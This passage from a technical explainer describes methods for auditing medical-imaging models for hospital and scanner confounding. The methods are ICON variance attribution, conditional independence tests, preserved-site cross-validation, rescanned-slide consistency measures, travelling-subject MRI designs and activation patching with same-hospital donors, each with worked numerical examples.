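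3. For each component, calculate its share of the layer's variance and multiply this by R², the fraction of the component that all the concepts and the outcome explain together.
4. Divide this amount among the concepts. Start with the variable that has the largest squared weight in v and add the rest in descending order. Each variable gets credit only for what it explains beyond those already included.
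5. Add up each concept's credit over all components. Whatever remains is the *unexplained share*.

The shares sum to 1 at every layer, so an auditor can track a concept's share from the first layers to the output. A large unexplained share means the model may encode something missing from the list, or encode a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture. Including the outcome gives the method a stand-in for unlabelled biology.

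### Tests in which the right answer was known

For the first test, Rane and colleagues generated simple images from a known causal model and trained 90 networks on them. Of 100 candidate concepts, only 15 affected the images. Another 60 were decoys, each correlated with one of those 15 but with no effect on the images. The researchers calculated each concept's true importance by varying it in the simulation and measuring how much of a layer's variance this caused. They then scored the error of ICON and seven other methods against these true values, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means none.

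At the penultimate layer, ICON's error was 0.22 and the best alternative's was 0.39. One layer earlier, the errors were 0.34 and 0.52. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, while the closest competitor at the penultimate layer needed about 5,000 to match it. As the decoys' correlation with real causes rose from 0 to 0.6, the credit that the linear probe gave irrelevant concepts grew to 8 to 12 times its original level, while the credit that ICON gave them rose by no more than a fifth.

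The simulation suits ICON in two ways. It defined true importance as a share of a layer's variance, which ICON estimates but probe and CAV scores do not. The real causes of the image were also uncorrelated, so when two candidate concepts overlapped, at least one was a decoy, and giving the shared variance to the stronger concept was usually right. In a hospital dataset, however, stain and tumour grade might be correlated and both affect the activations.

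The second test used skin images from ISIC 2019, a public benchmark. Rane and colleagues inserted a microscope-lens artefact into varying shares of the melanoma images, up to 90%, and trained a network on each version of the dataset. As the artefact became more common, the networks relied on it more. Removing it from the test images lowered the most affected network's balanced accuracy by 7 points. ICON's score for the artefact in the output layer rose from about 0% to 43%.

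They then audited a network trained without the artefact, using test images in which the artefact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always scored the artefact below 1%, while the linear probe scored it as high as 12%. In another test, they added an unfamiliar timestamp to images that already had the microscope artefact. ICON again scored the timestamp below 1%, while one CAV method's score varied between 0.5% and 11%.

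These percentages are shares of the total credit given to 18 labelled artefacts and diagnoses, not of the layer's variance. At least about 80% of the variance in the hidden layers was unexplained. The expected score of zero is an assumption, because an unfamiliar artefact can still change a network's output. Comparing the output for the same lesion with and without the artefact would test this.

### Binge drinking and brain age

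Nobody knew in advance which concepts were used by two models trained on brain MRI scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The first model distinguished people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do, with 60.0% accuracy (chance is 50%). Linear probes gave high scores to sex, body-mass index, a history of addiction and binge drinking itself. ICON gave sex the largest share of any concept in the output layer and binge drinking almost none, which suggested that the model mainly detected sex. Men and women differed in how often they binged (a correlation of 0.23).

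The researchers then trained a new model on people among whom sex and binge drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so it lost about two-thirds of the original model's advantage over chance. This supports ICON's result, although retraining only shows which features were useful for prediction in the training data and does not change anything inside the original model. The remaining 3.3 points above chance are about twice the standard error for the roughly 1,200 people tested, and may reflect a faint sign of drinking in the brain or another confounder.

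The second model predicted age with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in its predictions to actual age and under 1% to the other 30 concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. Those 30 concepts included imaging site, which neither ICON nor the probe ranked among the top five concepts after age. The probe gave high scores to several concepts correlated with age, above all employment status.

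Rane and colleagues ran two further checks on the eight concepts that either method had ranked in its top five. First, for each concept, they assembled two groups with the same age distribution, one with the concept's natural correlation with age and one without it. If the model used the concept as a clue to age, its error should be higher in the second group. The second check tested whether the predictions were still related to the concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. Because they ran eight of these tests, they required a p-value below 0.00625.

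| Concept | ICON | Probe | Change in error (years) | p-value, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 | 0.001 | not testable | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | < 0.001 |
| Alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
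| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | not testable | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant. The second check found a relationship only for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest. This match is weak evidence for the ranking, since ICON's scores for the second to fifth concepts are the same to three decimal places and blood pressure only just missed the threshold. The first check could not cover employment status, the probe's main finding, because some age groups had nobody in one of the employment categories. The second check also resembles ICON, as it accounts for the same variables in the same participants. The results support ICON's conclusion that these concepts hardly matter, but not its exact ranking of them.

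### When the strongest variable gets the credit

If two correlated variables explain the same variation, the data can't show which one to attribute it to. ICON attributes it to the stronger one. Rane and colleagues describe this as a convention chosen to reduce false positives. The drawback is that ICON may attribute almost nothing to a real shortcut that is closely tied to the outcome.

Suppose a model's output is 0.5 × outcome + 0.4 × site + noise, with all variables on the same scale and a correlation of 0.9 between outcome and site. A second model has the two weights swapped. In both models, outcome and site together explain 77% of the variance in the output. The table shows how four methods would divide that 77% between outcome and site.

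| Method | Weights 0.5 and 0.4: outcome / site | Weights 0.4 and 0.5: outcome / site |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable alone | 74% / 72% | 72% / 74% |
| ICON | 74% / 3% | 3% / 74% |
| Partial R² | 5% / 3% | 3% / 5% |
| Shapley R² | 39% / 38% | 38% / 39% |

The models are nearly identical, but ICON would pass the first and fail the second. *Partial R²* is the drop in explained variance when one variable is left out. It excludes the variance that either variable could explain, so here it makes both look unimportant. *Shapley R²* averages each variable's contribution over every order in which the variables could be added, which splits the shared variance about equally between them whether or not the model relies on them equally.

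None of the tests on real images covered this situation. The networks that relied on the microscope artefact were audited on images where its correlation with melanoma was 0.30, and the higher correlations appeared only in tests where the right answer was zero. An auditor can guard against the problem by calculating the site's share twice, entering the site first and then last. In the first model above, this gives a range of 3% to 72%, which shows that the data can't determine the site's share. Collecting audit images in which site and outcome are less correlated would narrow the range.

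Partial R² is still a useful comparison. In the simulation, it was slightly more accurate than ICON for the model's single output number (an error of 0.14 versus 0.15). It was less accurate in the hidden layers, where correlated concepts and limited data made its estimates unstable.

Rane and colleagues recommend supplying every labelled concept. In their simulation, ICON's error hardly changed as the number of concepts rose from 5 to 100. But Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, warn that adjusting for every available variable can introduce bias, and that the effect depends on the dataset. With ICON, the choice of labels can also hide a site signal. If the auditor supplies both the hospital and the average slide colour, ICON may attribute most of the signal to colour, and the hospital will look harmless even though its stain produced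 the colour.

### Conditional independence tests

An auditor who suspects a particular confounder, such as the hospital, can test for it directly. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) describes two tests. The *partial confounder test* examines whether the model's output depends on the confounder given the outcome. For a yes-or-no concept, this means comparing hospitals separately among positive and negative images. A simple correlation between output and hospital is not enough, because even a perfect tumour detector will give higher scores on average at a hospital with more tumours. The *full confounder test* examines whether the output depends on the outcome given the confounder, which means comparing positive and negative images within each hospital.

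| What the model detects | Partial test: output differs by hospital? | Full test: output differs by concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hospital | Yes | No |
| Only the concept | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

A significant result is therefore a warning in the partial test but reassuring in the full test. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a UK Biobank study that used both tests, also explains this. To calculate a p-value for the partial test, Spisak repeatedly shuffles the confounder's values in a way that preserves their relationship with the outcome. If the real values predict the model's output better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the output depends on the confounder in a way the outcome can't explain. The test needs only the outputs and labels, so the model doesn't have to be retrained. In models trained on brain-connectivity data from 1,865 people, the test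 detected confounding that standard corrections had failed to remove.

Coarse labels can cause false alarms. If hospital A treats more advanced cancers than hospital B, a detector that responds only to tumour tissue may give higher scores to A's positive images. The partial test will then show a dependence on the hospital. Using tumour grade as the outcome, instead of the presence of cancer, would remove some of this difference.

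Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, studied tests of whether two variables are related after accounting for a continuous third variable, such as age. They proved that if such a test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every possible distribution of the data, it detects real dependence no more than 5% of the time. Useful tests therefore need assumptions about the data. Their own test, which Rane and colleagues used for the brain-age model, predicts both the output and the concept from the other variables, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It relies on those predictions being reasonably accurate and can miss relationships that produce no correlation. The impossibility result does not apply when the variable being accounted for has only a few values, such as hospital A or B,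 because the auditor can test each group separately.

A statistically significant result can reflect a small effect. Scan date had by far the strongest test result in the brain-age model, but ICON attributed only 0.4% of the variation in predictions to it. Testing many variables also produces false alarms. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this in a small language model by giving each internal feature a synthetic decoy with similar correlations and keeping only the features that predict the label clearly better than their decoys. This selected 129 of 512 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. The selected features carry information about the label, but the model may not use them.

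All of these methods observe the model without changing it, so they can't replace causal tests such as activation patching. They also need images in which the concept and the site don't always occur together. The first COVID-19 datasets had none, so neither of Spisak's tests would have had anything to compare, and ICON would have divided credit between disease and source arbitrarily.

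## Testing on unseen hospitals and on tissue scanned twice

An auditor can also choose or collect test images for which knowing the hospital doesn't help. Several designs do this, and each leaves different explanations open.

| Design | What stays the same | What remains untested or mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Score within each hospital | The hospital | Differences between scanners or departments inside it |
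| Hold out whole hospitals | Nothing | Equipment, patients and labelling all change together |
| Rescan a slide | Patient, tissue and stain | Effects of staining, cutting and patient mix |
| Stain neighbouring sections in several laboratories | Patient and tumour | Effects of fixation and patient mix |
| Scan the same people at several sites | Person | Effects of whom each site recruits |

### Scoring within each hospital

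Within-site scoring compares only tiles from the same hospital, so a probe can't raise its score by detecting the hospital. The auditor calculates an AUROC for each hospital separately, then averages the results, giving more weight to hospitals with more positive–negative pairs. The probe that had learned only to tell hospital A from hospital B drops from 0.80 to 0.50.

Many probes will detect a mixture of concept and hospital. Suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves and it has an AUROC of 0.70 within each hospital, but it also adds one standard deviation to every score from A. It then ranks 89% of the pairs with a positive from A and a negative from B correctly, and 43% of the reverse pairs. With the same 2,000 tiles as before, the pooled AUROC is

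0.64 × 0.89 + 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.43 = 0.81.

The extra 0.11 in the pooled AUROC comes from the hospital. Adding the same number to every probe score from a hospital doesn't change their order, so the within-site AUROC stays at 0.70. The within-site AUROC therefore measures how well the probe detects the concept, and a higher pooled AUROC suggests that the probe also responds to the hospital. The pooled AUROC can also be higher for a biological reason, for instance if hospital A's positive patients have more advanced disease.

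The added amount does affect decisions once someone sets a cut-off. Howard and colleagues looked for this at the University of Chicago, the only contributor to TCGA's breast-cancer collection where most patients had African ancestry. They used 2,206 tiles from 20 of its patients, 17 with African and three with European ancestry. When networks trained on other Chicago slides predicted African ancestry, they were wrong significantly more often than networks trained without Chicago slides. We would expect this if they had learned to associate the hospital's slides with African ancestry. However, all the false predictions came from the three patients with European ancestry, and the significance test treated their tiles as independent, so it overstates the certainty.

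Within-site scoring needs hospitals that have images both with and without the concept. It also can't detect a shortcut within a hospital, such as one based on the different X-ray machines that two departments at Mount Sinai used.

### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Cross-validation divides the data into groups, called folds, that take turns as the test set. Ordinary cross-validation usually spreads a hospital's patients across several folds, so the model is tested on hospitals whose data it was trained on. *Preserved-site cross-validation* puts all of a hospital's patients in the same fold.

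Assigning hospitals to folds at random could leave one fold with most of the positive patients. Howard and colleagues therefore treat the assignment as an optimisation problem. Let m(s,c) be 1 if hospital s is in fold c and 0 otherwise. Let n(s,f) be the number of patients from hospital s in category f, such as "mutation present", let N(f) be the total number in that category, and let k be the number of folds. The best assignment minimises

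error = Σ_f Σ_c [ Σ_s m(s,c) · n(s,f) − N(f)/k ]²,

on the condition that Σ_c m(s,c) = 1 for every hospital, so that each belongs to exactly one fold. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the number of patients a fold has in a category and its equal share. Because the error is a sum of squares, this is called a quadratic programme, and standard optimisation software can solve it.

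Suppose four hospitals each supply 50 patients and the auditor wants two folds. Hospital P has 40 positives, Q has 10, R has 30 and S has 20, so each fold should have 50 positives and 50 negatives.

| Folds | Positives in each fold | Error |
|---|---|---|
| P and R / Q and S | 70 / 30 | 1,600 |
| P and S / Q and R | 60 / 40 | 400 |
| P and Q / R and S | 50 / 50 | 0 |

Balanced folds make the test fairer but don't remove the association between hospital and concept from the training data. In the best split above, a probe trained on P and Q can still learn that images from P are usually positive. This won't help it at R and S unless one of them produces images like P's. An auditor can guard against that by calculating the AUROC separately within each held-out hospital.

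### What happened to 58 predictions

Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features across the six TCGA cancers, using both kinds of cross-validation. The quadratic programme balanced the folds perfectly for 32 of the features. Another seven had substantially imbalanced folds, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals contributed patients.

Keeping hospitals together lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict with ordinary cross-validation, 51 had lower scores and 20 were no longer detectable. The largest drop, 0.291, was for genetic ancestry in breast cancer. The table shows some of the features with the largest drops and two that remained detectable.

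| Feature | Hospitals split across folds | Hospitals kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, squamous cell lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous cell lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

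Features that pathologists can see in tissue, or that have a known effect on its appearance, mostly kept their scores. Scores showed no difference for tumour grade in head and neck cancer or HER2 status in breast cancer, and fell only slightly for grade in kidney cancer and oestrogen- and progesterone-receptor status in breast cancer. TP53 mutations also remained detectable in breast, lung and head and neck cancer. Their frequency differs between TCGA's breast-cancer hospitals, so they are an example of a concept that is correlated with site but that a network can detect without relying on site.

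AUROCs well below 0.5, such as 0.404 for ALK, are hard to interpret. A shortcut may have had the opposite correlation with the genetic change at the new hospitals, but some of these changes are also rare, and with few positive patients an AUROC can fall below 0.5 by chance.

### Why a drop need not mean an artefact

A probe that has learned real biology can still score lower at a new hospital. The association it learned between tissue and concept may exist only among one hospital's patients. Howard and colleagues warn that preserved-site cross-validation can hide such an association. The feature it learned may also be present everywhere but look different on an unfamiliar scanner. Labels can also change meaning between hospitals, as they did for pneumonia at Mount Sinai.

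Ancestry in breast cancer is a good test of this objection because it is linked to tissue. Women with African ancestry more often have high-grade tumours and tumours without hormone receptors, so a network could have predicted ancestry partly from these features. But grade and receptor status are general features of breast cancer, and receptor status stayed detectable at new hospitals, so a network that relied on them should have kept some of its advantage over chance. An AUROC of 0.507 suggests that they contributed very little to its predictions, though it doesn't show that tissue contains no information about ancestry.

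The explanation is less clear in a study of sarcomas (cancers of connective tissue) and similar-looking tumours. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, trained classifiers to distinguish 14 tumour types using slides stained at one specialist London hospital. They tested them on other slides from that hospital and on 813 from a collection covering multiple institutions. Aperio scanners digitised both sets, so a change of scanner manufacturer can't explain the results. The table shows accuracy averaged over the tumour types.

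| Model | Same hospital | Multi-institutional collection |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 0.932 | 0.869 |
| Virchow | 0.921 | 0.859 |
| UNI-v2 | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 0.911 | 0.737 |
| ResNet50 (not a foundation model) | 0.821 | 0.466 |

Differences in staining or in patients could have caused the drop. A specialist centre may also receive unusually difficult cases from other hospitals. Adding 121 slides from the multi-institutional collection to the training data significantly improved four of the seven models tested. This doesn't show whether staining or patients caused the drop, because the added slides introduced new stains and new patients at the same time.

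In a more controlled comparison, Chai and colleagues also cut neighbouring sections from the same block of tissue for one case of each tumour type and sent them to 30 National Health Service laboratories for routine staining. They digitised the slides on three scanners. Stain colours grouped mainly by scanner, not by laboratory. In a two-dimensional map of UNI-v2's embeddings, tiles grouped by tumour type and then by scanner within each type. TITAN's embeddings showed little grouping by scanner. Neither model's embeddings grouped by laboratory.

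The maps show no grouping by laboratory, which might suggest that staining had little to do with the drop in accuracy. But a trained site probe might still identify the laboratory. With only one case of each tumour type, the apparent grouping by type could also be grouping by patient.

### What a probe should do on a rescanned slide

When two scanners digitise the same slide, each piece of tissue has the same correct label in both images, so a concept probe should give both the same score. For a linear probe, the scores before conversion to probabilities are equal if the scanner's effect on the embedding is perpendicular to the probe's weight vector, as with the shift between hospitals. Any difference shows that the probe responds to the scanner, to the alignment of the two images or to random variation between scans. The random variation can be estimated by scanning the slide twice on the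 same machine, or on two machines of the same model.

Filiot and colleagues found that changing the scanner shifted the embeddings of one foundation model, H-Optimus-0, by a roughly constant amount. If the shift were exactly constant, every probe score would change by the same number. The probe would rank tiles in the same order on each scanner and have the same AUROC, but its probabilities would differ. For example, adding 1 to every score would raise a tile's probability from 0.30 to 0.54. With a cut-off of 0.50, the same tissue would change from negative to positive.

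*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 384 breast-cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital. The researchers scanned every slide on five devices and resized the images so that each pixel covered the same area of tissue. They then tested classifiers that had been trained on TCGA slides to predict receptor status, HER2 status and tumour grade from the embeddings of 14 models. AUROCs stayed largely similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. No model was reliably robust, and neither a larger model nor more training data guaranteed robustness.

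A test on dividing cells shows how much a shift of this kind can matter. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained small networks to imitate foundation models on images from two scanners, then tested them on images from a third. Compared with training on expert labels alone, imitation raised one small network's AUROC on the unseen scanner from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the foundation model. But it did not significantly improve F1, which combines the share of flagged cells that are dividing with the share of dividing cells that the network flags. For the network that imitated H-Optimus-0, adding a constant to the scores raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762, and a cut-off chosen with labels from the new scanner did no better.

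On one scanner, the network flagged 21% of the cells as dividing, when 35% were. Methods that estimate the true share from a classifier's scores gave 4% to 9%, because they counted the scanner's effect on the scores as a difference in the tissue. An auditor who saw only the scores could make the same mistake and conclude that one hospital's patients had slower-growing tumours.

But the shift is not always constant. When Hou and Huang subtracted each scanner's average shift from the embeddings of new slides, the distance between embeddings of the same tissue on different scanners fell by only 39% for one model and 21% for another. Much of the scanner's effect therefore varied between regions, which can change the ranking of tiles as well as their probabilities.

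### How to score consistency

*SCORPION* (Ryu, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced the public dataset that Hou and Huang used. The dataset has 480 tissue regions from 48 slides, with five aligned scans of each region, for a total of 2,400 images. When Ryu and colleagues plotted the images by colour and by the features of a network trained on everyday photographs, images from different scanners overlapped heavily because tissue varies so much from region to region. When they plotted how each image differed from the reference scanner's image of the same region, the features separated easily by scanner. An auditor who compares unpaired images could therefore miss a scanner effect that is large enough to change a prediction.

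Five scanners form ten pairs, and Ryu and colleagues recommend reporting both the average consistency across pairs and that of the worst pair. Their basic model outlined areas of cancer and connective tissue. Agreement between its outlines on two scanners, where 100 means identical, averaged 84.9 across the pairs but was only 75.6 for the worst pair.

Consistency needs to be reported with a measure of accuracy, because a model that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly consistent but useless. When Ryu and colleagues trained models to be more consistent, agreement between scanners kept rising, but beyond a certain point the models' outlines became less accurate.

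For yes-or-no predictions, Thiringer and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which treats the scanners as raters and corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If predictions from the two scanners agree 90% of the time, kappa is 0.80 when half of all predictions are positive but only 0.44 when 90% are positive, because chance agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.82.

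The ScanGen benchmark uses a different measure. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six devices and predicted mutations in the gene EGFR. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the six scores by the absolute value of their mean, then averaged this ratio over specimens. The table gives the results for 224 test specimens.

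| Model | AUROC for EGFR | Variation across scanners |
|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 |
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 |
| Gigapath | 0.736 | 0.450 |

UNI's embeddings had looked unaffected by the scanner when mapped in two dimensions, but its predictions varied about as much as those of the other models. Carloni and colleagues then trained an added layer to bring scans of the same specimen closer together. Variation fell by 8% to 69%, and the AUROC rose slightly for every model. Predicting the mutation evidently didn't require the scanner-dependent part of the models' scores.

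The measure has a weakness because the scores are logits, which can be close to zero. Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 give a variation of 0.50, while scores of 2.1 and 2.3 give 0.05, although the difference is 0.2 in both cases. A few borderline specimens can therefore dominate the average.

For a linear concept probe, it is more informative to compare the scanner's effect with the concept's own effect:

1. Keep all scans of the test patients out of the probe's training data.
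2. On a reference scanner, calculate the gap between the average scores of tiles with and without the concept, before conversion to probabilities.
3. For each tile, subtract its score on the reference scanner from its score on the other scanner. The average difference is the systematic shift, and the standard deviation shows how much the effect varies between tiles.
4. Divide both by the gap from step 2. If the gap is 4 and the average shift is 1, changing the scanner has a quarter of the effect of changing the concept.
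5. Report the AUROC on each scanner and the share of tiles that cross the cut-off.

Measures of the embedding alone can't replace these steps. One common measure checks whether a region's nearest neighbour on another scanner is the same region. In one of the tests by Hou and Huang, correcting for the scanner brought this match rate to 99.7%, but the average distance between matching embeddings was still about three-quarters of its original value. A region can therefore be matched correctly even when its embeddings differ enough between scanners to change a probe's answer.

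Rescanning slides tests only whether a probe relies on the scanner. Both scans show tissue fixed, cut and stained by the same laboratory, so a probe that passes may still rely on any of these steps. If a probe or model fails, activations from the paired scans can be used in a patching experiment.

### Scanning the same people at several sites

Brain imaging allows a more complete test, because the same person can be scanned at several hospitals. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, scanned nine healthy men at 12 sites in 411 sessions. They combined these scans with an ordinary multi-site dataset of 805 people, some of whom had a psychiatric disorder. For each scan, they calculated the correlation in activity between every pair of 268 brain regions, giving 35,778 connection values.

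They modelled each value as a sum:

connection = overall average + equipment effect + recruitment effect + disorder effect + individual effect + noise.

In the ordinary dataset, the effects of equipment and recruitment can't be separated, because each site scanned different people on different machines. The nine travellers were the same people at every site, so consistent differences between their scans at different sites must come from the equipment or the scanning procedure. Once that effect is known, the remaining difference between sites in the ordinary dataset can be attributed to recruitment. Yamashita and colleagues fitted both datasets together, using only those participants in the ordinary dataset whose sites had followed a common scanning protocol. The table shows the standard deviation of each effect across connections, as a measure of its typical size.

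| Effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Individual | 0.066 |
| Equipment | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Recruitment, healthy participants | 0.027 |
| Recruitment, patients with schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Recruitment, patients with depression | 0.021 |

Both sides of the objection hold for these data. Equipment had a larger effect than any of the disorders, so a probe for a disorder could easily pick up the equipment effect. But the recruitment effect among healthy participants was about two-thirds as large as the equipment effect, so a method that removed every difference between sites would also remove real differences between people.

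The equipment effects also somewhat resembled the disorder effects. The average absolute correlation between their patterns was 0.13, and the highest was 0.31, between depression and one site's equipment. A probe direction for depression could therefore respond to that site's scanner even if depression were equally common at every site.

Recruiting more people at each site may not remove the recruitment effect. If all sites drew participants from one population, their averages should converge as they scanned more people. However, a model in which each site draws from a different population fitted the data better. This comparison used healthy participants from only six sites, and that model's advantage in predicting a left-out site was barely significant (p = 0.047).

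Data from the travellers can also be used to correct for equipment alone. Yamashita and colleagues estimated the equipment effects from half of the data and subtracted them from the other half, which reduced the measured effect by 29%. ComBat, a widely used method that estimates site differences without travellers, reduced it by 3%. Most of the effect remained even with the travelling-subject correction, perhaps because nine people are too few to estimate it precisely. *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* later used this correction on the data for developing its depression marker, but used ComBat on its independent validation data. The travelling-subject correction only works for sites the travellers have visited.

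The travellers were all healthy men aged 24 to 32, and the model assumes that a machine affects everyone's scan in the same way. That assumption may not hold for patients who move more in the scanner. The design also can't isolate the effect of a concept that occurs at only one site. All the autistic participants came from a single site, so the estimated effect of autism includes whatever was distinctive about the patients that site recruited.

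## Activation patching when concept and site travel together

A probe can detect a concept accurately at new hospitals and on rescanned tissue even when the model's prediction depends on something else. Activation patching can test what the prediction depends on, but if the source and target images come from different hospitals, the patch can copy the site signature along with the concept.

### How patching works

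Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure for language models. With two images, one containing the concept and one without it, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the image with the concept, called the donor, and store the activation of one component, such as a layer or an attention head.
2. Run the model on the image without the concept, called the recipient, and record the output.
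3. Run the recipient again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one. The later layers then compute their results from the replacement.
4. Subtract the output in step 2 from the output in step 3.

The output should be the model's score before conversion to a probability, because probabilities barely move once they are close to 0 or 1. Researchers often divide the effect by the gap between the donor's and recipient's scores, so that 1 means the patch reproduced the donor's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the result can be negative or exceed 1.

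In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) patched an image model trained to classify sounds from spectrograms. They copied activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner into the model's run on a recording of rain. Patching one module in the first block raised the "vacuum cleaner" score from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the model's answer. Patching the same kind of module in the second or third block also changed the answer. But two recordings can also differ in background noise and microphone, and a patch copies whatever the component encodes about those differences.

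An auditor can also patch a single direction. If d is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

z_patched = z_recipient + (d · z_donor − d · z_recipient) d.

Patching along d replaces the recipient's component in that direction with the donor's and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. A related method, *steering*, adds a fixed vector, such as a CAV, to the activation and needs no donor.

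Patching everything at once can be uninformative. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that if every path from the image to the output passes through the patched activation, the patched run reproduces the donor's output. For a classifier attached to a frozen foundation model, replacing a tile's whole embedding is therefore the same as classifying the donor tile. Patching reveals more about the model when it replaces only a part, such as one attention head, one direction or some of the tiles in a slide.

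### An effect of 1.2 that is mostly hospital

Suppose an activation has the form

z = c·u + s·v,

where c is 1 if the tile contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and s is 1 for hospital A and 0 for hospital B. The directions u and v have length 1 and are at right angles. (In the earlier formula for a CAV, c and s stood for the shifts themselves, which are u and v here.) The model's output is

y = 0.2c + 1.0s.

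A linear probe can predict the concept perfectly by projecting this activation onto u. It would be just as accurate if the output weight on the concept were 0 or 5, because that weight doesn't affect the activations. Patching can distinguish these models because its effect on the output depends on the weight.

But the answer depends on the donor. If the donor is a positive tile from hospital A and the recipient is a negative tile from hospital B, patching the whole activation raises the output from 0 to 1.2. The concept contributes 0.2 of this increase and the hospital contributes 1.0. An auditor who labelled the tiles only by concept would attribute all 1.2 to the concept, six times its real effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists patching correlated variables together as one of the method's main risks.

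Choosing donors and recipients at random doesn't solve the problem when the concept is present in 80% of A's tiles and 20% of B's. In 64% of positive–negative pairs, the donor comes from A and the recipient from B, for an effect of 1.2. In 32%, both come from the same hospital and the effect is 0.2. In the remaining 4%, the donor comes from B and the recipient from A, and the effect is −0.8. The average is

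0.64 × 1.2 + 0.32 × 0.2 − 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.8.

Steering gives the same result. The difference between the class averages is u + 0.6v, and adding it to an activation raises the output by 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The hospital accounts for three-quarters of that increase. Using more tiles makes the estimate more precise but leaves it at 0.8.

### Choosing donors from the same hospital

The simplest remedy is to use only pairs whose donor and recipient come from the same hospital. In the example, every such pair gives 0.2, the concept's real effect. For steering, the auditor can subtract the average negative activation from the average positive activation within each hospital, then average the two differences. This gives u, and adding it also raises the output by 0.2.

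A *two-by-two design* measures the hospital's effect as well. The auditor keeps the recipient fixed, here a negative tile from B, and patches in donors from all four combinations of concept and hospital:

| Donor from | Without concept | With concept | Effect of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hospital A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Effect of hospital | 1.0 | 1.0 | |

The cell with an effect of 0 is a control. Its donor is a different tile from the same hospital with the same concept label, so in real data the spread of results in this cell shows how much patching changes the output for reasons other than concept or site.

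The design also shows whether the effects of concept and hospital depend on each other. Suppose the model adds another 0.5 when both are present, so the bottom-right effect becomes 1.7. The concept then has an effect of 0.2 on B's tiles and 0.7 on A's, and the interaction is

1.7 − 1.0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.5.

An average of the two effects, 0.45, would describe neither hospital. Same-site donors from B alone would miss the stronger response at A.

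Rescanned pairs test the equipment separately. Suppose the scanner accounts for 0.6 of the hospital's 1.0, and staining and patients for the rest. If two scans of a tile differ only in the scanner, patching the whole activation from one to the other changes the output by 0.6. The concept is identical in both, so patching along u has no effect. Patching along the direction of u + 0.6v changes the output by 0.21, so this supposed concept direction also contains the scanner. If the scans are aligned, the auditor can also replace the activation at each position with one from the same piece of tissue, which isn't possible with two unrelated tiles.

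Using donors from the same site does not rule out every alternative explanation. Tiles with tumour may also have more cells or come from a different department's scanner, and the patch will copy these differences if the activation encodes them. Matching donors by scanner, or by known biology other than tumour, can rule out more explanations, but each extra condition leaves fewer pairs.

### Controls for steering

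Researchers often compare a steering effect with the effects of random directions of the same length. In an activation with 1,000 coordinates, a random vector as long as u + 0.6v would typically raise or lower the example's output by about 0.04. The contaminated effect of 0.8 easily passes this test. The control shows that the direction affects the output more than a random one typically would, but not whether it represents the concept or the hospital.

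A better control repeats the whole process used to find the concept direction. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) does this in language models, using a control direction that goes through the same steps but has no basis in real diagnoses. The study also steers with a direction for a mismatched concept.

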